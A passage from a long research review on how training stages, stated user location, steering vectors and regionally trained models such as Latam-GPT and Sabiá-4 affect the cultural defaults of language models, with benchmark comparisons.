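Supervised fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, and much of it has nothing to do with culture. Sahu and colleagues labelled 65% of their CulturaX sample as cultural, but only 12% of the prompts they checked in Dolci, the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3. Mathematics made up over 40% of those prompts. The difference is probably exaggerated, because the CulturaX sample included as many documents in Amharic as in Spanish, and documents in small languages may have more local content. Still, a model's habits in answering cultural questions could depend on fairly few examples.

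The count of places in those examples does not explain the shift towards Japan either, because India was the most common place in Dolci's cultural prompts. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 7B named India 43 times and Japan 35 times. Afterwards it named India 97 times and Japan 395 times. Fine-tuning may have changed the kind of answer the model gives, from a plausible continuation to a tidy example, and Japan may be a country that writers often choose for such examples. Sahu and colleagues labelled the prompts but not the answers, so Japan could also be more common in the answers.

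Two other experiments point to the same stage. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on either of two public datasets and tracked the opinions in their answers during training. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration, but WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, made the 3B Llama model's answers on the subject 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral. Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, barely changed the share of neutral answers but made supportive ones 15 points more likely.

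*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared base, fine-tuned and finished versions of models built on Llama 2 and Mistral. The models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game played by American, Indian and Nigerian English speakers. Fine-tuning raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 points on the American transcripts, 20.3 on the Nigerian and 15.2 on the Indian. But the base models had guessed only 5% to 8% of the words correctly for each group. A gap already present after pretraining would hardly have shown at scores that low, so fine-tuning may have exposed the gap instead of creating it.

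Even fine-tuning intended to improve cultural fit can narrow a model's answers. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that training on cultural instructions brought models closer to the target cultures but made their output less diverse.

### How preference training can enlarge a small majority

Preference training starts from the probabilities that earlier stages have left behind. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard formula for its ideal result. For two possible answers, A and B, it comes down to

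odds after = odds before × e^(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

The reward is a score for how much raters like an answer, and β sets how far training may move the model from its starting point. If answers A and B have equal rewards, training doesn't change the odds of one against the other, so any lean from pretraining remains.

Suppose a model is equally likely to describe a Japanese festival or a Mexican one, and 55% of raters prefer the Japanese one. A common way of turning votes into rewards gives the Japanese festival a reward that is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 1, the model would describe the Japanese festival 55% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 10, it would do so 88% of the time, and the Mexican festival would appear in only 12% of answers even though 45% of raters preferred it.

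Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model to favour one side of cultural questions, such as individualism over collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those on subjects left out of training. They also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer belonged to it. Two kinds of preference training had similar effects. The experiment shows that one-sided training can have these effects, but not how often they occur in practice, because real training data mixes many aims and is rarely so lopsided.

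With ordinary public data, preference training seems to do less. Bhatia and colleagues found that it usually left the opinions from fine-tuning in place, because the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style. One method still raised support for climate action by 27 points, so calling the changes minimal, as they do, is too strong. When they trained on pairs of answers written to express opposite opinions, another method raised support for immigration by 53 points. A third method, which penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, hardly changed that support.

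Ryan and colleagues found that Starling, a reward model, clearly favored some countries over others. A reward model scores answers during preference training, and Starling was trained on GPT-4's ratings. Across 554 questions about countries, its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. Japan came third of the 19 countries compared, behind Britain and Canada. But the assistant trained with Starling kept a ranking close to its base model's, which counts against Starling's ranking as an explanation for Japan's popularity in CROQ. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the scores had little effect because preference training included few questions about countries.

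Reward models keep some biases from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, and the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. The base models already differed in the same direction.

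Evidence on how reward models treat dialects is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that African American Language is rare in public preference data and that some reward models reversed their choice between two answers when the text was in that dialect. Elle found that reward models preferred some of the dialect's words in isolation but penalised full passages to a degree that varied by model and task.

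### Dividing the blame

Pretraining is the most likely cause when a model doesn't know a local dish or mistakes its name for an ordinary word. Later stages can hide such a gap or make it more visible, but they contain too little text about most places to fill it. Supervised fine-tuning is the most likely cause of the concentration on a few favourite countries, because the OLMo models changed most at that stage. The evidence for this is moderately strong in English, but the explanation is untested in Spanish. The Gemma results also show that post-training doesn't always narrow a model's choice of countries.

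In these experiments, the evidence of narrowing is weakest for preference training. But the experiments used public data, and the leading companies' own preference training could have a larger effect. Picking a different public dataset would not necessarily help. Among the post-training datasets that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, even the most balanced had 65% American forms, and the least balanced had 90%.

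The OLMo versions and the method for questioning them are public. Researchers could ask each version the Spanish questions with the same prompt and count how often it chooses each Spanish-speaking country. The counts would show when Mexico becomes the most frequent choice and when countries such as Honduras are no longer chosen.

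## What changes when the model is told where the user is

Users cannot retrain a model, but they can tell it where they live. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is right for most pumpkins there.

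### One added sentence

Veselovsky and colleagues assembled 11,974 questions with two possible answers each, usually one American and one from France, Russia, Turkey or Bangladesh. Some asked for the user's likely name, and others for the city where the user probably lived. The rest were about customs, such as the most common alcoholic drink "around here", with rakı and whiskey as the options. The researchers tested seven models, all from 2024: GPT-4o, Aya 8B, two sizes of Gemma 2 and three versions of Llama 3.1.

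The researchers asked the questions in English and in the local language, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Their main measure is the share of local answers when the question is in English and states the country, minus the share when it is in the local language and doesn't. This gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali.

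The prompts compared in this measure differ in language as well as in whether they state the user's country, so a model's better English could account for part of the gap. The questions about the United States avoid this problem because both versions are in English. Gemma 2 9B chose the American answer 59.9% of the time when the prompt named no country, and 89.5% of the time after "I live in the United States". Adding that sentence alone therefore made a large difference. The result also shows that the model did not simply default to American answers in English.

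Refusals may explain part of GPT-4o's gap. When it was not told the user's country, it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Declining is sensible when a stranger asks where they live, but any refusals that the researchers counted as errors would widen the gap.

### Why the gain points to unused knowledge

"I live in Turkey" contains no information about Turkish names or drinks, and a prompt does not change the model's weights. If the model then picks rakı, either it learned during training that rakı goes with Turkey or, with only two options, it ruled out the American one. A harder test on Gemma 2 9B therefore offered one option from each of the five countries, so guessing would score 20%. The model picked the Turkish answer 28.5% of the time when its only cue was the Turkish language, and 84.1% when the prompt named Turkey.

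With no country stated, the model seems to have guessed the context wrong, even though the language was a good clue, since most people who write in Turkish have some tie to Turkey. Adding a single local word before the question, such as *baklava*, *lira* or *Istanbul*, was often enough to correct the error, and it shrank the gap dramatically in every model and language. *Barrilete* had much less effect in Salerno and Vilar's conversations about kites, perhaps because it is a weaker clue than *Istanbul* and because writing a whole text in Argentine Spanish is harder than choosing between two answers.

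That study included neither Spanish nor Portuguese. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, tested both on Gemma 2 2B, a very small model. They asked it about everyday norms with and without a phrase such as "I am from Mexico", keeping the language the same. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly and the average score out of 10 that another model gave its open-ended answers.

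| Country | Multiple choice, no country | Multiple choice, country stated | Free answer, no country | Free answer, country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 31.8% | 46.5% | 5.29 | 5.91 |
| Mexico | 13.3% | 24.4% | 5.29 | 5.78 |
| Bolivia | 14.5% | 22.8% | 5.20 | 5.94 |
| Portugal | 28.7% | 33.5% | 5.28 | 5.85 |
| Brazil | 17.7% | 23.4% | 5.62 | 5.96 |

Naming the country helped everywhere, but it did not make the model equally useful to everyone. In the multiple-choice test, the model did better on Spain with no country named than on Mexico or Bolivia with the country named. The model seems to lack knowledge about Mexico and Bolivia, which naming the country cannot supply. However, scores on the free-form answers hardly differ between the three Spanish-speaking countries, so they don't confirm this explanation. Google's Gemini generated the reference answers, so the test may also reward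 answers about Bolivia that match Gemini's.

### Finding where the location takes effect

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. After each layer, every token has a state, a list of thousands of numbers. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and Veselovsky and colleagues wanted to know which of them cause the model to give a Turkish answer when the user says "I live in Turkey."

The researchers used a method called activation patching. First they ran the model on a question with the country stated and saved the state of the last token after a given layer. Then they ran it on the same question without the country, replaced the last token's state at that layer with the saved one, and let the model finish. They repeated this layer by layer.

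If the model gave a local answer in the second run, the saved state could have carried either the location or a finished answer. To tell which, the researchers labelled the options A and B in the first run and 1 and 2 in the second. If the model replied with a letter, it had copied the answer. If it replied with the number of the Turkish option, only the location had been transferred.

Replacing the state in an early layer had little effect, because later layers drew on the rest of the prompt and overwrote it. Replacing it in a late layer made the model answer with letters. Replacing it anywhere from about layer 23 to layer 30 made the model answer with the local option's number. The same layers mattered when only the language of the first run indicated the country, but the effect was weaker. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) also found that interventions for local culture worked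 best in deeper layers, where they interfered little with the transfer of knowledge from English.

### Adding the location back as a vector

If the location changes the state in a consistent way, it should be possible to add that change without mentioning the place. Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the states for many prompts with the country and for the same prompts without it, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector, v:

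v = average state with the country − average state without it

new state = old state + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the shift. In an invented example with two numbers per state, the averages are (3, 1) with the country named and (1, 2) without it, so their difference, v, is (2, −1). With α = 2, the model's state shifts by (4, −2) at each new token it writes.

The researchers also built a "universal" vector for each country by averaging the vectors of the other four, so Turkey's universal vector uses nothing from prompts about Turkey. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer in the five-option test.

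| Country | Language only | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

On average, a country's own vector closed 43% of the gap between using the language alone and stating the country, and the universal vector closed 27%. Neither had much effect for France. The researchers tried 35 combinations of layer and strength and reported the best one for each country. If they chose it using the same questions they measured results on, the figures overstate the vectors' effect.

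The vectors capture more than a list of facts. One built only from questions about names raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 42.6% to 66.7% in the two-option test. The universal vector is harder to interpret. In the two-option test, it worked best for the United States when the researchers subtracted it, so it probably encoded, in part, "not American". The five-option test is better evidence because ruling out the American answer still leaves four others.

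If a universal vector does make a model give more weight to the culture that a language suggests, it could help in Turkish without anyone having to name Turkey. But Spanish could indicate any of some twenty countries, so the vector might only strengthen the model's existing bias towards one of them. Vectors made from samples of each language have a similar problem because regions that share a language code get the same vector, as *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) acknowledges.

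### What stating the place costs

Veselovsky and colleagues also gave the models 24 open requests, such as a recipe for a local dish or a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 answers to each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with higher scores meaning more alike. Gemma 2 9B's average score over five languages was 0.331 when the prompt named no country, 0.372 when it named the country and 0.338 with steering. GPT-4o's answers lost much less variety when the prompt named the country; their score rose from 0.317 to 0.324.

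Some of this loss of variety is what the user wanted, since thirty American recipes are bound to be more alike than thirty from anywhere in the world. Asked in English for a local dish, Gemma 2 9B offered a Tuscan bread soup when the prompt named no country, shrimp and grits when it named the United States, and Texas chili when steered with the American vector. Steering may preserve more variety than naming the country partly because it makes fewer of the answers local.

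Stereotyping is a more serious problem. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated answers as more stereotyped when the prompt named the country than when it did not. In four of the five languages (all but French), it rated steered answers as less stereotyped than answers to prompts that named the country, and in all but Turkish it rated them as more faithful to the culture. The margins of error overlap in most of these comparisons, and only the drop in stereotypes in English and the gain in faithfulness in Bengali are clear.

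Steering can also produce answers from a nearby country instead of the intended one. When the researchers asked in English for a traditional dance, the vector for Turkey produced the *dabke* of Lebanon and Syria, and the one for Bangladesh produced *Bharatanatyam*, from southern India. A vector for Honduras could conceivably produce Mexican answers in the same way.

Steering with a simple averaged vector can also make answers worse. In Bounhar and colleagues' tests of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, it improved the multiple-choice results but lowered the score for free answers in Spanish from 5.88 to 2.74 out of 10. When the researchers instead trained vectors on pairs of better and worse answers, the free-answer score was about 6.2.

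Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, steered models towards particular cultures with vectors built from internal features that respond to recognisable subjects, such as tea or olive oil. When open-ended requests named no country, 60% of Gemma 2 9B's answers most resembled its internal representation of the United States or the United Kingdom. Two other models compared steered answers with answers to prompts that named the country. For Mexico, they rated the steered answer more faithful in 16 of 25 comparisons, less faithful in 5 and equally faithful in 4. Steered answers also mentioned rarer aspects of the cultures, which suggests that the models had more local knowledge than naming the country brings out.

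The advantage of steering over naming the country in the prompt is probably overstated. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest steering strength at which steered answers scored higher on culture than answers to prompts naming the country, then compared the two. A fairer test would choose the strength on one set of requests and compare the answers on another. The researchers also found that steering helps even when the prompt names the country, which is more useful because a developer could do both. They warn that too much steering could produce caricatures.

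People who use a chatbot through a website have to rely on words, because adding vectors requires access to the model's internal states. Only the developer has that access unless the weights are public.

### One request, written three ways

Suppose someone asks in Spanish for a notice inviting the neighbours to celebrate the national holiday with food and games. Without the user's location, the model can't determine which holiday is meant. It falls on 16 September in Mexico, 18 September in Chile and 20 July in Colombia. A good answer would leave the date blank or ask for the country, but a model that guesses might give a Chilean user the Mexican date.

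In the second version, the user adds "I'm in Chile". That settles the date and makes the model more likely to call a kite a *volantín*. The model may also now fill the notice with stock customs of the day, such as empanadas and *chicha*.

In the third version, the user writes: "I'm in Punta Arenas, in the far south of Chile. The notice is for a block of flats with many pensioners and some Venezuelan families who arrived recently. Be friendly, use *ustedes*, avoid slang and don't mention alcohol." A model that has information about the city could suggest moving the games indoors, because September is cold and windy there. More local colour would make this notice worse, because the newcomers might not understand local expressions.

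The table shows which of the four causes of a wrong answer each version can be expected to repair.

| Cause | No location | Country only | City, audience and register |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | No | No | Only if the user supplies the facts |
| It has the knowledge but does not use it | No | Partly, with a pull towards famous customs | Mostly |
| It guesses the wrong context | No | Yes for the country, no for the city and readers | Yes |
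| Its values differ from the user's | No | No, and it may substitute a national average | Only where the user states a preference |

The entry about missing knowledge has some experimental support. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether people in short stories followed the etiquette of 75 countries. Seven small models were right 43% to 51% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Adding the relevant rule of etiquette to the prompt raised that to 64% to 71%. Gemma 2 27B rose from 55.8% to 79.2%. The gain is unsurprising because the rule nearly gave away the answer, but a user who knows a local fact can add it to the prompt in the same way. For example, Chilean law bans kite string coated with ground glass. If the model lacks that fact, the resident can tell it to put a warning in the notice.

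Telling a model where the user is works less well for conveying local values. Wedgwood and colleagues found that saying where a user lived barely moved models' survey answers towards local opinion. Knowing the country is also not enough to tell whether particular neighbours would welcome alcohol.

### Who should supply the context

Users know their own circumstances best, but they have to do the work of describing them. Someone whose country matches the model's default gets a usable notice from a one-line request, while the resident of Punta Arenas has to realise that more detail would help and then write a paragraph. The extra work takes a few seconds per request and falls mostly on people whom the models already serve less well.

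An app can often tell the model where users are so that they don't have to. A Chilean bank can state in its system prompt that customers are in Chile and mean a pension company when they write AFP. A general chatbot can store the country after the user has mentioned it once. But the stored country can go out of date when the user moves, and it may not apply to everyone in a family that shares an account.

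Device location needs no effort from the user, but it only shows where the phone is. A Peruvian in Madrid who asks about income tax probably needs Spain's rules, but if she asks for a birthday message to her mother in Arequipa, she needs Peruvian Spanish. The experiments blur the distinction between where people live and where they are from, since Veselovsky and colleagues wrote "I live in" while Bounhar and colleagues and Khanuja and colleagues wrote "I am from". The two phrases mean the same for someone who has never moved, but an app that treats them as equivalent will get either a migrant's residence or her origin wrong.

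Location is also sensitive. A tax question usually requires the user's country and perhaps their state or city, but never their street address. An app could share only the country with the model, tell the user it has done so, and let them change it. Someone hiding from a violent partner or living somewhere without legal status may have good reason not to share even their country.

An app that isn't told where a user is could guess their background from names and dialect, which are already in the text. Associating *Sergey* with Russia helped models in Veselovsky and colleagues' test, but it could also lead a model to treat a Sergey born in Buenos Aires as Russian. If surnames indicated background correctly 80% of the time, an app that relied on them would misjudge 200,000 people in a million, and most of them would never learn why their answers were different.

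How much a guess about a user's background matters depends on what the model does with it. If a user writes *vos tenés*, replying with *vos* is polite and easy to reverse. Inferring that she is Argentine and explaining Argentine labour law is riskier, because people also use *vos* in Uruguay, Paraguay and much of Central America. Inferring her religion, income or views on marriage from a Quechua surname would be stereotyping even if the guess were usually right. It seems reasonable for a model to let weak clues influence its wording, to check before relying on them to explain public rules, and not to infer values from them at all.

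### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about locale

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, includes the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. That guideline applies to the notice with no country specified, though guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override.

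In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says it wants its systems to speak with local accents, respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values. It is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. In ChatGPT, localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". An Argentine could presumably read about the Malvinas and a Briton about the Falklands, but both should get the same account of who governs the islands. The rule is harder to reconcile with the aim of reflecting local values, since advice to an eldest child about taking a job abroad may depend on those values but is neither tone nor fact.

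*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to seek clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but lists unnecessary clarifying questions on simple tasks as a fault. It also asks Claude to respect preferences that users would not think to mention. Its example is about programming languages, but a Chilean's expectation of Chilean Spanish would also fit. On political, religious and other divisive subjects, it notes that what people consider appropriate may vary between regions and cultures.

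The constitution lets businesses that build on Claude supply information about their users, so the Chilean bank's system prompt is allowed. In one of the constitution's examples, a business has told Claude to use only formal English, and a user writes in French. If Claude can't tell whether the business meant to require English or just formality, Anthropic suggests that it might answer formally in both English and French.

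The constitution tells Claude to avoid "unfounded assumptions about a user's age" based on indirect clues. The same reasoning would apply to nationality, though the sentence mentions only age. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a more general case for openness, arguing that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can challenge unfairness. For example, a user can't challenge a model's guess about her country if she never sees it.

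## Latam-GPT and other models trained on local data

Training a model on more Bolivian text might teach it facts that it can't learn from being told the user lives in Bolivia. Several groups in Latin America have built models on this idea. The best known is Latam-GPT, which Chile launched on 10 February 2026.

### How CENIA built Latam-GPT

CENIA started with Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter base model that Meta released in 2024, and continued its pretraining on text from the region. CENIA then applied supervised fine-tuning. Its model card, a copy of which is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes these two stages and doesn't mention preference training.

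The new text contains about 297 billion tokens from 20 countries, on subjects from festivals and mythology to economics and medicine. That is roughly 2% of the 15 trillion tokens Meta had already used to train Llama 3.1. Launch reports mentioned more than eight terabytes of data, but 297 billion tokens at about four characters each take up little more than one terabyte, so most of that data was probably not used in training.

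Sources also differ on the number of partners. Context reported more than 30 institutions in 2025, TeleSemana reported about 60 from 15 countries in October 2026, and the model card lists more than 75.

### What it cost

The Buenos Aires Times, in *Latam-GPT* (2026), put the cost of development at US$550,000, mostly from CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America, and CENIA itself. Araujo (2026), in *Local Knowledge at a Price*, calls a regional foundation model a "multi-million-dollar bet". A rough calculation suggests how both could be right. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

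6 × 70 billion × 297 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ operations

An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 87,000 hours for this. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $260,000, so $550,000 could pay for one full run and some trials. It could hardly cover the salaries of everyone who collected and cleaned text at the partner institutions as well. The $550,000 also doesn't include Meta's original training, which took about 50 times as much computing.

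In October 2026, CENIA and Microsoft signed a two-year memorandum of understanding. The first phase includes $250,000 in credits for CENIA to use on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, until February 2027, as well as technical help and joint research. TeleSemana stresses that the credits are computing capacity, not cash. They help pay for running and extending an existing model, so adding them to the $550,000 would not give the cost of building it.

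The memorandum does not specify the terms on which other people may use, modify or redistribute the model. CENIA released the June 2026 version under Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, which allows most commercial use but requires the largest technology companies to get Meta's permission. Because of this restriction, "open-weight" is more accurate than the "open source" label used in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (Linna, 2026). The terms for future versions are still unsettled, but if CENIA builds them on Llama again, Meta's conditions will apply whatever CENIA and Microsoft agree.

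### The case for a regional model

CENIA's first argument for Latam-GPT is that it can be more accurate about Latin America than global models. Carlos Aspillaga, the engineer who described the Neruda test, told Context that global models are meant to cover all the world's knowledge, while his team had chosen "a niche where we can actually outperform them". He expected the model to be most useful in schools and other places that need accurate information about the region.

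Latam-GPT also aims to train engineers. Aspillaga said that Latin American engineers could still adopt existing techniques and build their own know-how, but that this might no longer be possible in five years. Rodrigo Nogueira, who runs the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, also argues that Brazil must master every stage of building language models "before the window closes". Even if Latam-GPT doesn't outperform other models, the engineers who train it will be better prepared to train the next one.

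The project's supporters also want public control. Chile's science minister, Aldo Valle, said that Latin America "cannot simply be a passive user or recipient" of AI. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, says companies and public institutions will get the model free, and suggests hospitals could use it for logistics. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' data abroad, and no supplier can withdraw the model or change it overnight. But it would need expensive equipment, because the model's weights alone take up about 140 gigabytes of memory.

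Much of this control comes from where the computers are and who holds the weights, not from the training text. A hospital could run Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen the same way. Maritaca sells a service with a similar benefit, *Inference 100% in Brazil*, which processes prompts in São Paulo so that they don't leave the country.

### The case against

CENIA and its partners made Latam-GPT by further training a model from Meta on data they had collected, although the project's page, *LATAM GPT*, describes it as "the first foundation model created completely within Latin America". They developed the first version on Amazon's cloud and now use Microsoft's. CENIA plans to train later versions on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, which would make the project less dependent on American companies.

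Alejandro Barros, a professor of industrial engineering at the University of Chile, told the news agency AFP that such a small budget left Latam-GPT "no chance" of competing with the major models. CENIA's chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, says the project isn't trying to compete with other initiatives, according to Bove (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*. His answer is fair if Latam-GPT is better on Latin American subjects, but otherwise most users have little reason to choose it over a stronger general model.

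Even an advantage in a narrow area can be hard to keep. Araujo points out that a model adapted from a 2024 base inherits that base's limits, while companies release better open models every few weeks. Singapore's national programme has dealt with this by switching to newer base models. For *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), it continued pretraining two Nvidia models, with 30 and 120 billion parameters. CENIA could likewise train newer models on its collection of text, which will outlast any one model. Araujo goes further and asks whether the region needs to train models at all, or should instead publish good data that every developer can use.

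Speakers of Indigenous languages have gained little so far. At the launch, the developers were still only planning to add material in these languages. Araujo says the training text includes some, but CENIA has optimised the model only for Spanish, Portuguese and English. CENIA has worked on Indigenous languages separately, for example with a translator for Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island.

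### Whether Latam-GPT answers better

CENIA released Latam-GPT without any test results and promised to publish a technical report later. In March 2026, *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, the paper on LatamQA, included a blank row for Latam-GPT in its results.

Araujo's *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (2026) is the most useful independent evaluation. Araujo once co-wrote a paper with Soto, though the findings are hardly flattering to Latam-GPT. The paper compares Latam-GPT with Meta's own assistant built on the same base and with two newer models less than half its size, using six tests. CENIA released two of the tests, CHOCLO, which has 104,847 machine-written questions about Latin American culture, and Trueque, which has 500 human-reviewed questions. The other four cover general abilities in Spanish.

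| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional culture) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional culture) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotions) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 51.2 | 50.4 | – | 52.0 |

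(Gemma scored below chance on HeadQA, which Araujo attributes to a fault in the test.)

Latam-GPT came first on CHOCLO. Araujo attributes the lead to the regional text, which supplied relevant facts missing from Gemma's and Qwen's training data. But Llama, the model Latam-GPT is built on, beat Gemma by 6.3 points without the extra regional training. Latam-GPT scored only 1.9 points higher than Llama, so most of its lead over Gemma probably comes from Llama, which has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma.

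With so many questions, a gain of 1.9 points is too large to be luck, but it is still small. Wrong answers fell from 62.4% to 60.5%. CENIA produced both the questions and the training text, so some questions may come from documents the model was trained on. On Trueque, Latam-GPT led Llama by 13 questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. Gemma led Latam-GPT by 64 questions, too large a gap to be chance.

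The gain may have been small partly because Llama had already been trained on a lot of Spanish and Portuguese. If 8% of its 15 trillion tokens were in languages other than English, that is 1.2 trillion tokens, about four times CENIA's collection. The Basque research centre HiTZ trained the same family of Llama models on a collection that *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8* puts at 4.2 billion tokens, about a seventieth of CENIA's. Yet in *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2*, HiTZ reports that its model beat Llama "by a large margin" on Basque tests. Each extra token of Quechua or Guaraní might therefore help more than an extra token of Spanish, though billions of tokens in either Indigenous language would be very hard to find.

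### Why the general scores fell

Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns from new text. Continued pretraining changes the internal numbers that store what the model already knows, and does nothing to protect them. Developers can reduce the loss by mixing in other material. The SEA-LION team, for instance, used questions and answers, mathematics, scientific reasoning, computer code and paired translations instead of relying mainly on web pages.

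Fine-tuning could also be responsible. Araujo argues that it normally raises academic scores, and cites Llama's increase from 79.3 to 83.6 on MMLU, an English test. Latam-GPT scored almost 16 points below Llama's assistant on MMLU-ProX. That gap looks too large for fine-tuning to explain, but MMLU-ProX is harder than MMLU, and Meta's fine-tuning may have prepared its assistant for such questions better than CENIA's did.

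Some of the loss may come from badly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge. MMLU-ProX and MGSM give credit only when the final answer matches exactly, so a model that formats its answers badly loses marks. On HeadQA, which uses ordinary accuracy, Latam-GPT scored about as well as Llama. A user has also reported on the LatamGPT project's page that the model can get stuck repeating the word "assistant". Formatting cannot explain the whole loss, since Latam-GPT still got 78.8% on MGSM. CENIA could help settle this by releasing the version from before fine-tuning.

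Each result comes from a single run, and Araujo switched off step-by-step reasoning in Gemma and Qwen, which may have lowered their scores. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes a public site, LatamBoard, where anyone could run regional tests on models such as Latam-GPT, GPT and DeepSeek under the same conditions.

### PatagonIA and Sabiá-4

The LatamQA paper does have results for another regional model, PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish and comes from Chile's Instituto Sistemas Complejos de Ingeniería and the company WideLabs. In Spanish, it correctly answered 82.0% of the questions on Spanish-speaking Latin America, just above GPT-4.1-mini (81.5%) and below Mistral-medium (83.9%). It led GPT-4.1-mini by 1.5 points on questions about Brazil, asked in Portuguese, but trailed it by 1.1 points on questions about Spain.

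One would expect that pattern if regional training had helped a little, but the paper gives no score for whatever model PatagonIA started from. It also gives no separate result for PatagonIA on Chile, where a specialized Chilean model should have its largest advantage.

Brazil has a clearer success. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Maritaca AI and the legal information company Jusbrasil. They continued pretraining an unnamed general model on Portuguese text and Brazilian law, then trained it to handle long documents, fine-tuned it on examples that included legal tasks, and finished with preference training. The table compares it with its predecessor and two leading models of early 2026, both at their high reasoning settings.

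| Test | Sabiá-3.1 | Sabiá-4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal laws (%) | 77.8 | 97.4 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
| Drafting as a lawyer (0–10) | 7.21 | 7.49 | 8.73 | 8.90 |
| Drafting as a judge (0–10) | 4.97 | 5.08 | 6.99 | 7.48 |
| Brazilian exams (%) | 82.4 | 86.6 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
| Conversation (% of wins against GPT-4o) | 44.6 | 53.8 | 60.2 | 68.1 |

On federal laws, the error rate fell from 22.2% to 2.6%, less than a quarter of Gemini's. Each question gives an excerpt from a law or the name of one, and the model picks the matching name or excerpt from five options. Brazil has more than 50,000 federal laws, decrees and similar acts, many of them obscure, so a model trained on the texts has a large advantage.

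Legal work also involves drafting, which was tested with real bar and judicial exams and their official marking guidelines. Sabiá-4 scored only 0.28 points out of 10 higher than its predecessor on the lawyers' writing tasks and 0.11 higher on the judges', and stayed well behind Gemini. Training on legal texts apparently improved its recall of Brazilian law without making it much better at building an argument. Even the improved recall may be partly due to a better starting model.

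Among cheaper models, the smaller Sabiazinho-4 scored 7.02 on drafting as a lawyer, while GPT-5 mini scored 6.37. A Brazilian law firm with thousands of routine documents might reasonably prefer Sabiazinho-4 to a stronger but more expensive model. Maritaca has since introduced a newer model, S5, which it advertises in *Intelligence that speaks your language*.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Continued pretraining takes a lot of text and computing power. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to correct how a model represents people's values in under 15 minutes on a single chip. They used the World Values Survey to define 63 groups in China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education. They then asked each model, 100 times per group, to answer as a member of that group and rate how important God was in their life from 1 to 10.

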